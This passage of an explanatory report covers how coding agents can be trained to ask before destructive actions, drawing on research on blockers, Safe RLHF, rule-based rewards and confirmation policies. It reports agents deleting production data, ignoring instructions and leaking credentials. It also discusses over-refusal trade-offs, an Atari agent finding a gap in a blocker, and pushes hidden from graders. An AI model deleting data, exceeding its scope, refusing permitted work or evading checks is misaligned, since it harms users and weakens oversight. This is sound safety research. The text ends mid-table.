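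| Build output that takes five minutes to regenerate | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 1 | 1 in 5 |

The formula treats a as fixed, but frequent questions may make users less attentive, so how carefully they read has to be measured. q depends on what the agent has already checked. Running `git status` requires nothing from the user and may bring q close to zero or one, so the agent should usually run checks like this before it considers asking.

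At the assumed accident rate, asking a question before every task would waste time. Across 10,000 tasks, the questions would take 10,000 minutes and prevent at most two losses of 2,400 minutes each. Raters who find the typical question annoying are therefore right. But when the agent is about to destroy an untracked, hand-written file, q may be one half, and a one-minute question is well worth asking.

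A reward model trained on comparisons learns a much higher threshold. If 55% of raters prefer the rollout that didn't ask, the Bradley-Terry gap against asking is 0.2. If 99% reject the destructive rollout, the gap against destruction is 4.6. For an attentive user, asking then improves the expected score only if q × 4.6 exceeds 0.2, so q must be above 4.4%, or 1 in 23. That is about 100 times the threshold of 1 in 2,400 calculated from the actual time lost. An agent trained this way might still ask about `experiment.py`, but it wouldn't ask before taking a 1% risk of destroying a week's work.

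Because the formula has no term for severity, this error would remain with unlimited comparisons and raters who saw everything.

### How many clean trials it takes

After training for caution, a developer has to find out whether the accident rate is low enough. If the true rate is p, the chance of no accidents in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the accident rate after n trials without an accident. The bound is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, and this result is known as the rule of three.

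A test with 1,000 clean trials therefore rules out only rates above 0.3%. An agent with the assumed rate of 0.02% would pass such a test without an accident 82% of the time. Ruling out rates above 0.003% takes about 100,000 clean trials, and a rate of 0.003% would still mean 30 accidents in a million sessions. One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Showing an improvement takes even more trials. If training halved the accident rate from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need roughly 235,000 rollouts of each model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. The trials also have to resemble real use, because even a hundred thousand runs in one folder are poor evidence about any other folder.

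*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast rare behaviour from a small test. A single run shows only whether a prompt produced the bad behaviour that time, but a developer can estimate the prompt's probability of producing it by sampling many outputs or using the model's own token probabilities. The method transforms the ten highest probabilities in the test so that they should fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time for requests for dangerous chemical and biological information.

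For deletions, the method would estimate the chance of a destructive command in each test folder. A folder where that chance is 1 in 200 would stand out even if a single run there went well. But the forecasts can be wrong by a factor of ten, so they can serve as warnings but not as a safety bound. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real use, and they didn't test file deletion.

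### A guarantee for agents that ask for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a more hopeful setting, in which the agent keeps learning while it works and can ask a mentor for help. At each of T steps, the agent faces a new situation and either acts or queries the mentor, who shows the action they would take. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, defined here as any irreparable harm, and the chance of avoiding it through all T steps is the product of these chances. The agent never observes them, and it can't test whether an untried action is catastrophic without risking catastrophe. The goal is an agent that ends up almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help in an ever smaller share of steps.

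The first, negative result is that for any agent whose share of queries shrinks to zero, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 as T grows. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each section independent of the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

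The positive result depends on assumptions that rule out such problems. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn in the technical sense. Local generalization must also hold, meaning that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

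The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that don't match the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy drawn from this set, but it queries the mentor occasionally at random and whenever the proposed action has no precedent in a similar enough situation. Under the assumptions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the rate at which it queries the mentor both go to zero as T grows.

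The bounds on the query rate and the extra risk approach zero very slowly as the number of steps, T, grows. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on total queries scales as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out other factors. For a million steps, this is 100,000 queries if n is 1 and about 720,000 if n is 10. The bound on the extra risk scales as T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T. For n = 10, this is still above 1 after a million steps, which is too high to rule out any level of risk.

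Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* to an agent that also has to do useful work in an environment with no resets. Their bound on queries grows a little more slowly and is about 530,000 per million steps for n = 10. They state that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The theorem's assumptions fit coding agents badly. Its mentor sees the situation and demonstrates an action that is nearly always safe. Grigorev saw a proposed `terraform destroy` but shared the agent's mistaken belief about the state file, so consulting him offered no protection. Users also disagree about what an agent may delete, so thousands of them aren't equivalent to one mentor with a fixed policy.

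Local generalization is harder still. Two folders can differ by only one file, and that file can determine whether `git clean -xfd` is harmless. Plaut and colleagues would reply that a good description of the two folders puts them far apart, and that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, not the description. But to measure that distance, a coding agent has to notice that `experiment.py` matters, which is most of the difficulty. The 2025 paper compares this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. In Shumer's case, the agent probably thought it was removing its own temporary folder, which is a very familiar situation.

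The 2025 paper also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, but the agent at PocketOS did not know that the volume held production data.

Coding agents have two advantages over the agent in the theorem. That agent starts with no knowledge, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about backups, databases and version control. According to the 2025 paper, an initial data set could considerably improve its bounds. The theorem also allows no second attempts, but a developer can copy a folder, let the agent wreck the copy and start again. The guarantee doesn't apply to coding agents, but the strategy of acting in familiar cases and asking in unfamiliar ones still looks sound.

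### Why sparse feedback might be enough

Instead of drawing rollouts at random, a developer can collect more accident pairs by preparing folders in which unsaved work sits beside build output. If 20% of rollouts in those folders destroy the work, about 320 of 1,000 comparisons would pair a destructive rollout with a safe one. That is 16 times the 20 accident pairs in 50,000 random comparisons. Because the developer knows what each folder contained, raters can see what was lost. Matching folders that hold nothing valuable would teach the agent when not to ask.

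Prepared folders cover only the dangers that someone thought of. Few developers would have included, for example, a log file that the shell runs as a script. But the most common accidents are probably more ordinary, and prepared folders directly address the shortage of examples.

Developers can also adjust for severity, most simply by counting each accident pair many times, but this multiplies the raters' errors too. At a weight of 450, one wrong judgement counts as much as 450 ordinary ones. Having ten raters judge each of the 20 pairs would guard against that and require only 200 judgements.

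Giving accident pairs extra weight makes the reward model fit them more closely, but if 99% of raters reject the destructive rollout, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is still 4.6 points. The developer can widen the gap by m points by adding a margin m for severity, so that training minimizes −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m). To reproduce the threshold of 1 in 2,400 when a question lowers the score by 0.2 points, the gap would have to be about 480 points. Scores that large would probably destabilize training, and a single false alarm would outweigh everything else the agent did well. A moderate margin could still lower the threshold a good deal, and a written rule or a barrier in the harness could cover the worst cases.

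How much a few examples help depends largely on whether the agent applies what it learns to other tools. The model already has general knowledge about consequences, so feedback may only need to teach it to use that knowledge when choosing commands. If the agent learns from `experiment.py` to check whether another copy exists before it removes anything, the same habit would protect a database table or a cloud volume. If it learns only that `git clean` is risky, both remain exposed, and the developer needs separate examples for every tool.

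Experiments with simpler agents offer modest evidence that caution can develop without constant supervision. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated control agents to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as a robot arm having pushed an object off a table. Their method needed less experience and fewer human interventions than existing methods. But the agents asked for help after entering an irreversible state, which would be too late for a coding agent. A robot simulator also allows far fewer kinds of mistake than a developer's computer.

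Experiments with human blocking, in which a person stops an agent's dangerous actions during training, address the problem more directly. To test transfer in coding agents, researchers could train an agent on Git accidents alone and then ask it to clean up databases and cloud accounts.

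## Experiments on learning from a few human interventions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human blocking on Atari games, before coding agents existed. The goal was for an agent to learn a game without causing a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because the agent learns to avoid mistakes only after making them.

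### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

For about four and a half hours, a person watches the agent play a slowed-down game, checking each proposed action before it takes effect and blocking any that would be catastrophic. When the person blocks an action, the game receives a safe one instead and the agent receives a penalty. The researchers then train a classifier, the Blocker, on these decisions to imitate the person. They set its threshold so that it errs toward blocking harmless actions rather than allowing catastrophic ones. The Blocker replaces the person for the next 12 to 24 hours of training, which run at full speed, and the researchers never turn it off.

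Nobody minds if an agent dies in an Atari game, so the researchers chose outcomes to treat as catastrophes.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result behind the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 1 death per 10,000 frames, down from 50 |

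Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

In Pong, 120 catastrophes were enough to train the Blocker. It also worked on agents it hadn't been trained on, including one the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. A few examples can therefore be enough if the danger is easy to recognize.

Penalties alone did worse. After the period of human blocking, a comparison agent still received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped it from causing one. Its catastrophe rate became low but didn't appear to reach zero. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned about avoiding catastrophes. Once an agent avoids a danger, it stops seeing examples of it, and further training can change how it behaves in that situation. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action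 kept varying between one in a billion and 30%.

The Blocker's worst failure came in Road Runner, where an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of Level 1. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

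A coding agent under pressure to finish could find similar gaps. For example, a blocker trained only on shell deletions might miss a Python script like the one in Grigorev's story about Codex.

### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

hours of oversight = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, so collecting them works out to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

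Coding agents rarely destroy anything, so they are more like the agent that has already learned. At the assumed rate of 2 accidents in 10,000 rollouts, a reviewer who spends one minute on each rollout would need 10,000 hours to see 120 accidents. With prepared folders in which 20% of rollouts destroy something, the reviewer would see that many in 10 hours. Saunders and colleagues likewise recommend seeking out catastrophes to reduce the labour.

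Robotics researchers have kept developing the method. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system called RLIF that assigns a negative reward whenever a person intervenes, so the person's correction doesn't have to be good. Most such systems still need an operator to watch the robot and decide when to step in.

### A separate model for harm

A penalty has to be weighed against the agent's other rewards. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to set that balance during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper studied chatbot replies, such as answers to requests for help with a crime. Raters judged which of two replies was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They also labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

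The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, R. The harm judgements train a cost model, C, whose score is positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones. Training then aims to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where E means the average over replies and d sets how strict the limit is. To solve this, the method adjusts the language model's parameters θ and a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, in turn:

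min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R] + λ(E[C] + d)

λ is the price of harm in units of helpfulness. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. Once the model is within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed prices between 0.01 and 100. The extreme prices sacrificed one goal for the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable price.

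Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67%) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

Keeping the scores apart has clear attractions when harm is rare. Thousands of raters who mildly dislike questions affect only the reward model, so they can't outvote a few who saw a wiped database. The cost model also learns from the safe or unsafe label on each reply, through an extra loss term:

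−log sigmoid(s × C), where s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one

Training can therefore use a single destructive rollout even without a safe one for comparison. A developer could also fill the harm data with prepared accidents without changing the helpfulness data, although Dai and colleagues used the same replies in both datasets.

The limit on average cost is less suited to rare accidents. Dai and colleagues first required every reply to be harmless, then switched to the average because that was hard to enforce. If a harmless rollout has a cost of −1, a destructive one has a cost of 5, and d is 0, then an accident rate of p gives an average cost of −1 + 6p, which stays below zero until one rollout in six is destructive. At 2 accidents in 10,000, the constraint is easily satisfied, so λ falls towards zero and training optimises for helpfulness alone.

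Making the limit stricter doesn't help much. To allow at most 1 accident in 10,000, d would have to be 0.9994. At twice that accident rate, the average would exceed the limit by only 0.0006, and an error of 0.001 in the cost model's average score would hide the excess. In the three rounds, the cost models classified between 85% and 96% of replies correctly, which is far too imprecise. Averaging only over prepared folders works better, because a 20% accident rate there gives an average cost of 0.2 and λ rises as intended.

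More than half of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts were harmful, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, HC-RLHF, that replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee. Such a guarantee is closer to what a developer wants for deletions, but high confidence about a rare event still requires a great many trials.

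### Training agents on safe and unsafe tool use

More recent experiments train language models on their tool use. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a second model simulates the tools' responses. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete files, and the agent should infer that it must keep important ones.

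Plaut collected 3,888 rollouts from 27 models. Evaluator models gave each rollout separate safety and helpfulness scores from 0 to 3. He then paired rollouts on the same task whose scores differed by at least two points and trained four open models on the pairs with direct preference optimization. Each training run used 72 tasks and left the other 72 for testing. An evaluator whose scores had not been used in training judged the results.

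Before this safety training, the 19 open models tested typically acted at the first opportunity. When asked to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a drug, one of them guessed the new dose and overwrote an existing order. After the training, the same model asked for the dose and checked that it had the right medication.

When Plaut then trained the safer models for helpfulness, they kept an average of 84% of the safety gain. This is more encouraging than the forgetting in Pong, although he hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak. When he trained for helpfulness first, safety training then removed nearly all of the gain in helpfulness.

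Across all the training configurations, models that gained more safety also lost more helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on the average of both scores only produced another point near the same line. Some rollouts in the data showed better behaviour, gathering information first and then completing the task safely.

The way Plaut selected pairs may explain part of this. He lists typical scores for several kinds of behaviour:

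| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Offers clear options without acting | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Checks first, then acts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 |

Refusing, asking and checking first all get full marks for safety, so the safety pairs don't teach a model which of the three to prefer. The pairs based on the average leave out the most useful comparison, checking first against unsafe completion, because checking first scores only 1 to 1.5 points higher and the minimum gap is two. For `experiment.py`, this would exclude a comparison between an agent that inspected the folder before cleaning it and one that wiped everything. Plaut says the small number of pairs in this data set may explain the poor result, and notes that other ways of combining goals might do better.

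He didn't vary the number of dangerous examples across his training configurations, so the results don't show how few would be enough. He also split the tasks at random between training and testing, so a tool in a test task may have appeared in training.

### When caution means doing less

An agent can improve its safety score by using its tools less. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after supervised fine-tuning (training to reproduce sample outputs) on AgentAlign, a published set of agent safety examples. The model's success rate fell from 64% to 17% on one test of multi-step tool use and from 86% to 65% on another. The original work on AgentAlign reported little loss, but it measured usefulness on easier tasks.

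*Mind the GAP* (2026) found a related problem in comparisons between models. Under neutral instructions, the share of sessions in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call ranged from 21% to 80% across six models. Among sessions with at least one tool call, the range was 11% to 24%. Most of the apparent difference in safety came from how often the models used tools at all. A falling rate of unsafe deletions is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how many tasks the agent finished.

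The trade-off isn't inevitable. *HazardArena* (2026) trained a robot on safe tasks and found that it also carried out 39.6% of matched hazardous instructions. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut this to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks went from 46.0% to 47.4%. But the hazard in those tests was in the instruction, whereas a coding agent told to "clean the folder" has to discover the danger itself.

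Several recent training methods try to avoid rewarding inaction:

- *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) keeps a demonstration of a risky task only if the agent both finished the job and met the safety conditions.
- *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates malicious requests, which the agent must refuse, from innocent but sensitive ones, for which it must get the user's confirmation.
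- *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) cuts each rollout off just before the model's final response, discards those in which the harm has already happened, and leaves the model's response alone if it is already safe.

The last design is the closest to a person blocking an Atari move, because it corrects the decision before the harm is done. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit safety check between planning and acting, and trains it on comparisons of whole rollouts. Such a check could prompt the agent to run `git status` before it deletes anything.

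### Whether caution carries over to new tasks

Ideally, an agent trained with sparse feedback on a few kinds of accident will also be careful with unfamiliar tools. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They trained a small Llama model to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-records tasks. GPT-5.2 had safety rules in one version, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and no safety rules in the other.

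| Teacher | Imitation error on training tasks | Imitation error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Without safety rules | 15.77 | 16.93 |

Both versions learned the training tasks about equally well, but on new tasks the error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the other teacher. The pattern was the same for a simulated drone that had to avoid forbidden regions or withstand disturbances.

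Slutzky and colleagues argue that safe behaviour is inherently harder to extend to new tasks, because a small change in the task can require a large change in the safe response. They prove a version of this for a simple class of control problems, where the difference can be arbitrarily large, though in some cases their bound doesn't guarantee any difference. The idea fits coding well, since a single extra file can make a cleanup harmful.

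Their result may not apply to coding agents. Imitation error measures how far the trained model departs from its teacher, not how often it does damage. The model also had only about a billion parameters and learned only by imitation. A more capable agent might still learn the general habit of checking for another copy.

Training a model to be cautious in conversation is an even less reliable way to make it cautious with tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in text, with no tool calls in the training data, and then tested whether they still made the corresponding tool calls. The training carried over to tool use in some runs but not in others, and there was only one run for each model and training recipe.

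### What a blocker has to see

In Pong, a person can see the paddle approaching the bottom of the screen, and the Blocker receives the same image. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the overseer could avert at the last moment without any skill at the game. At PocketOS, by contrast, a successful response to the `volumeDelete` request would have looked the same whether the data was disposable or the company's only current copy.

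The command also doesn't always describe what will happen. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) points out that scripts, build files and binaries can do more than their names or the command text suggest. The finished task may not reveal unsafe behavior either. *SNARE* (2026) describes four coding agents that were asked only to migrate a database and all leaked production credentials in the process. A reviewer who checked only the migrated database would have no reason to mark any of those rollouts as unsafe.

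Guard models now do the Blocker's job for language-model agents, with mixed results. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that a guard trained only by reinforcement learning worked better across varied agents than one that first learned from labelled examples. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guard reduced the share of runs in which a computer-using agent finished its task unsafely from 37.8% to 33.3%. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe success and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that would have succeeded safely. So few outcomes changed that the improvement could easily be due to chance.

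Coding does have one advantage over Atari, because a shell command can usually wait as long as the reviewer needs. Saunders and colleagues had to slow their games down so that a person could intervene. While the command waits, the harness can show the reviewer what it would do. *Shall We Approve?* assumes a container with snapshots and rollback, and requires approval before a command's effects become permanent. For the cleaning task, a reviewer could then see `experiment.py` in a list of deleted files that had no other copy, which would be nearly as easy to spot as the position of a paddle in an Atari game. Labels collected this way would also record why the command was blocked, so they should be more useful for training than a yes or no alone.

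This doesn't work for a volume on another company's servers, because a local snapshot can't restore it. The agent or the harness has to find out which services use the volume and whether an independent backup exists before anyone decides whether to delete it. If a reviewer approved deleting a "staging" volume on the agent's word, and the agent had guessed wrong, training would treat that guess as correct behaviour.

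## Training on written rules about when to ask

A grading model can use a written rule such as "confirm before force-pushing" to label thousands of rollouts, while a reviewer who approves or blocks a command labels only one case. Rules are attractive when accidents are rare because people have to decide only once what should happen. If the rule is just an instruction in a prompt, the agent can still break it, as Replit's agent did with a clear instruction. To train on the rule, a developer has to turn it into a score.

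### From a sentence to a score

The developer first has to make the rule precise enough to check. "Confirm before force-pushing" doesn't specify whether the rule covers a branch that nobody else uses, or whether a user who typed "force-push it" has already confirmed. A grader might also miss `git push origin +main`, where the plus sign forces the push without the word "force". A better rule would require the agent to name the commits at risk and get the user's approval before any push that could remove commits from a shared branch, unless the user has already approved that push.

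Next, the developer builds test scenarios from disposable repositories and a simulated user. In one, a colleague has uploaded a commit that the agent's copy lacks, and the user has only said "get my changes up". The agent should merge the colleague's commit, or ask before overwriting it. In another, the user has said the agent can overwrite his own branch, so it should go ahead without asking. The second scenario is needed because an agent that asked before every push would pass the first.

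The grader then answers narrow questions about each rollout. Did a push remove commits from the shared branch? Had the user approved that push? Did the agent name the commits at risk? To answer, the grader needs the commands, their output, the user's messages and the state of the shared branch before and after.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, developed a way to turn such answers into a reward. They worked at OpenAI on chatbots, and their formula adds the rules to an ordinary reward model:

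total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is usually the grader's probability that a statement about the output is true, and each w is the weight of that statement. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues take pairs of outputs that the rules rank and minimise

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse output − total reward of the better one)

This loss is zero when the better output scores at least one point higher. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a rollout that silently force-pushes over the colleague's commit and 1.2 to one that stops to ask. The loss is 1.8. Fitting might then produce a weight of −2 for "removed shared commits without approval" and +0.5 for "asked and named the commits at risk". If the grader assigns a 95% probability to the first statement for the silent push and 90% to the second for the question, the totals become 0.1 for the silent push and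 1.65 for the question, and the loss is zero. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices in the asking rollout more likely.

If the agent hides the push inside a deployment script and the grader sees only the script's name, pushing without asking may keep its 2.0 points and score higher than asking.

### What rule-based rewards changed in chatbots

Mu and colleagues wrote rules for requests involving erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The rules specified which requests the model should refuse, which it should answer, and what a good refusal looks like. Researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's prompts. A model generated the rest of the training examples, including four replies of differing quality for each of about 6,700 conversations.

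They compared a model trained only for helpfulness with one that also learned from human safety labels and one that used rule-based rewards. Human evaluators, who didn't know which model had written which reply, found this trade between unsafe compliance and over-refusal:

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
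| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human labels removed the unsafe replies but made the model refuse about 15% of safe requests. Training on rules removed more than half of the unsafe replies and added few refusals of safe requests. The share of safe replies was 97.3% with rules and 100% with human labels, a difference of only a few replies, because the evaluation included just 70 requests that called for a firm refusal. A larger automated test showed the same pattern (94.0% with rules and 99.0% with human labels).

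The first model trained on the human labels did much worse, refusing every safe request in the test. Mu and colleagues found that the comparisons for safe requests included too few low-ranked refusals, so the model hadn't learned that refusing could be wrong. Similarly, a coding agent trained only on dangerous deletions could learn to ask before safe ones too.

The experiment also gives some evidence about how much human feedback a developer needs. When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 completions, the model trained on them did slightly worse than the rule-trained one on both measures. Different people labelled the two sets, so the comparison is rough. The count of 518 also leaves out the good deal of human judgement that went into the rules.

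Training on written rules depends on how accurately the grader applies them. On the hand-labelled replies, the smallest grader was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Models trained with weaker graders were about as safe but refused more often, which suggests that they learned to refuse before they learned when not to. With deletions, a weak grader could instead make an agent too willing to act, because the grader might not detect that anything was lost.

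Mu and colleagues summarise the balance with an F1 score, which gives the two errors equal weight. That would be an odd choice for deletions. Suppose a coding agent had the error rates in the table, each unsafe action destroyed 40 hours of work and each needless interruption took one minute. The model trained with human labels would then waste less time overall if more than about 1 in 530 tasks were dangerous, and the rule-trained model would waste less if fewer were.

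OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, that it had already applied the method, and The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports the company's claim that the method had been part of its safety measures since the launch of GPT-4. Those measures concerned what a chatbot writes, which a grader can judge from the conversation alone. Judging an agent's deletion also requires knowing about files and servers that may never appear in the conversation.

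Developers have since trained models on much longer written guidance. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes training Claude on documents that fit its constitution (a long description of the behaviour Anthropic wants), on example responses to difficult questions, and in varied reinforcement learning environments. All three helped reduce misaligned behaviour in tests designed to elicit it in unfamiliar situations. Adding tool definitions to the training data helped even when the model didn't use the tools, perhaps because the examples then looked more like agent sessions. These results don't isolate the effect of any single rule, including a rule about deletions.

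### What developers have written

The rule closest to everyday coding is in the prompt for OpenDev, the open-source terminal agent. Bui instructs the model to consider how reversible an action is and how much it could affect, then lists three categories that require confirmation:

- Destructive operations include deleting files or branches, dropping database tables, killing processes and overwriting uncommitted changes.
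- Hard-to-reverse operations include force pushes, hard resets, removing packages and changing the automated build and release process.
- Actions visible to others include pushing code, sending messages and modifying shared infrastructure.

Bui adds that permission for one action doesn't carry over to other contexts, and that the agent should investigate unfamiliar files before deleting them because they may be the user's unfinished work. The second instruction applies to `experiment.py`.

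The list and the general principle can conflict. The principle allows the model to remove a `build` folder that one command can regenerate, because the action is local and easy to reverse, but the list requires confirmation before deleting files. Elsewhere in the same prompt, Bui tells the model never to announce an action without calling the tool in the same response. The model has to infer that this rule doesn't apply when it is asking for permission.

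The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, relies much more on consequences (OpenAI, 2025). The agent should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer approaches it can reverse itself over ones the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a dry run, such as `git clean -n`. It should also assume that its actions have real effects, even if it thinks it is in a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, because OpenAI wants behaviour in tests to match behaviour in real use.

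Another section of the Spec requires the agent and user to share an understanding of the agent's scope, including which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause. The agent must stay within that scope even if going further seems to be in the user's interest, and so must any sub-agents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that these rules are meant for agents that have to fill in missing details on their own.

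In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They think clear rules make most sense when errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check the model's behaviour. Losing a company's only database seems to be such an error. They also worry that training a model to follow a narrow rule even when it doesn't help the user could affect its behaviour more broadly, by teaching it to care more about covering itself than about the user's needs. Such an agent might ask pointless questions to avoid blame. For ordinary requests, they want Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous.

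OpenAI is training its models towards the Spec, although it acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect it. Anthropic says its constitution plays a "crucial role" in training. Neither company has explained how a particular sentence about side effects becomes a reward. Mu and colleagues found that graders were more accurate when they answered specific questions than when they applied a large policy all at once, so "minimise side effects" probably needs to be broken down into questions such as "did the agent do a dry run where one was available?"

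OpenDev's rules are only instructions to the model, because the harness runs whichever model the user chooses. Bui found that agents follow such instructions less reliably in sessions longer than about 15 tool calls. For example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit quietly stops doing so after 20 calls. OpenDev therefore inserts short reminders just before decisions that tend to go wrong. Eight conditions trigger a reminder, including the agent retrying an action that the user has refused, but a first attempt to delete something is not among them.

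### A confirmation policy that can change

OpenAI also trains its models to follow a policy supplied as an instruction for computer use, in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model learns to follow both a platform-level policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that a developer can adjust. In ChatGPT and the API, OpenAI supplies the confirmation policy in the system message, which ranks above the user's instructions. This lets the company change the policy quickly if it finds a problem, without training a new model.

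A model trained this way should ask before making a purchase because its written policy requires it, and should stop asking if the policy no longer does. To teach this, a developer would presumably have to use the same task with different policies. For example, the agent should ask before deleting an old log file if the policy is "ask before any deletion", but not if it is "delete log files freely". If every training scenario used the same policy, a model could memorise it and ignore the system message.

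OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports these scores, where 1.00 is the best possible:

| Model | Financial transaction | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
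| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The models are nearly perfect on payments and important messages. The general confirmation score has stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, so newer models haven't improved on it. If the score is the share of cases the model handled correctly, it still gets about seven in 100 wrong. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases. With 100 per model, the dip for GPT-5.3-Codex could easily be chance, but with 1,000 it would probably be real.

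Rules about payments and emails are easy to apply because these actions are easy to recognise before they happen. The agent at PocketOS knew it was deleting a volume but was wrong about what the volume held, and a high score on payments is weak evidence that an agent will avoid that kind of mistake. General confirmation may include deletions, but OpenAI doesn't define the category. The scores also don't measure how an agent behaves when the policy doesn't mention an action, or after a hundred tool calls, when the policy is far back in the prompt. They come from computer-use tasks, whereas a coding agent does most of its damage through a shell or an API.

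### One loss by three routes

Suppose a small shop keeps its orders in a single database on a cloud volume, with no backup. Its developer asks an agent to free some disk space and get the tests passing. The agent might have learned a command rule, which requires it to ask before running `rm -rf`, a hard reset, a force push or `DROP TABLE`. Or it might have learned a consequence rule, which requires it to ask before removing data that has no other copy, unless the user has requested that removal.

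The agent could lose the orders in any of these ways:

| What the agent runs | Does the command rule apply? | What the agent must find out to apply the consequence rule |
|---|---|---|
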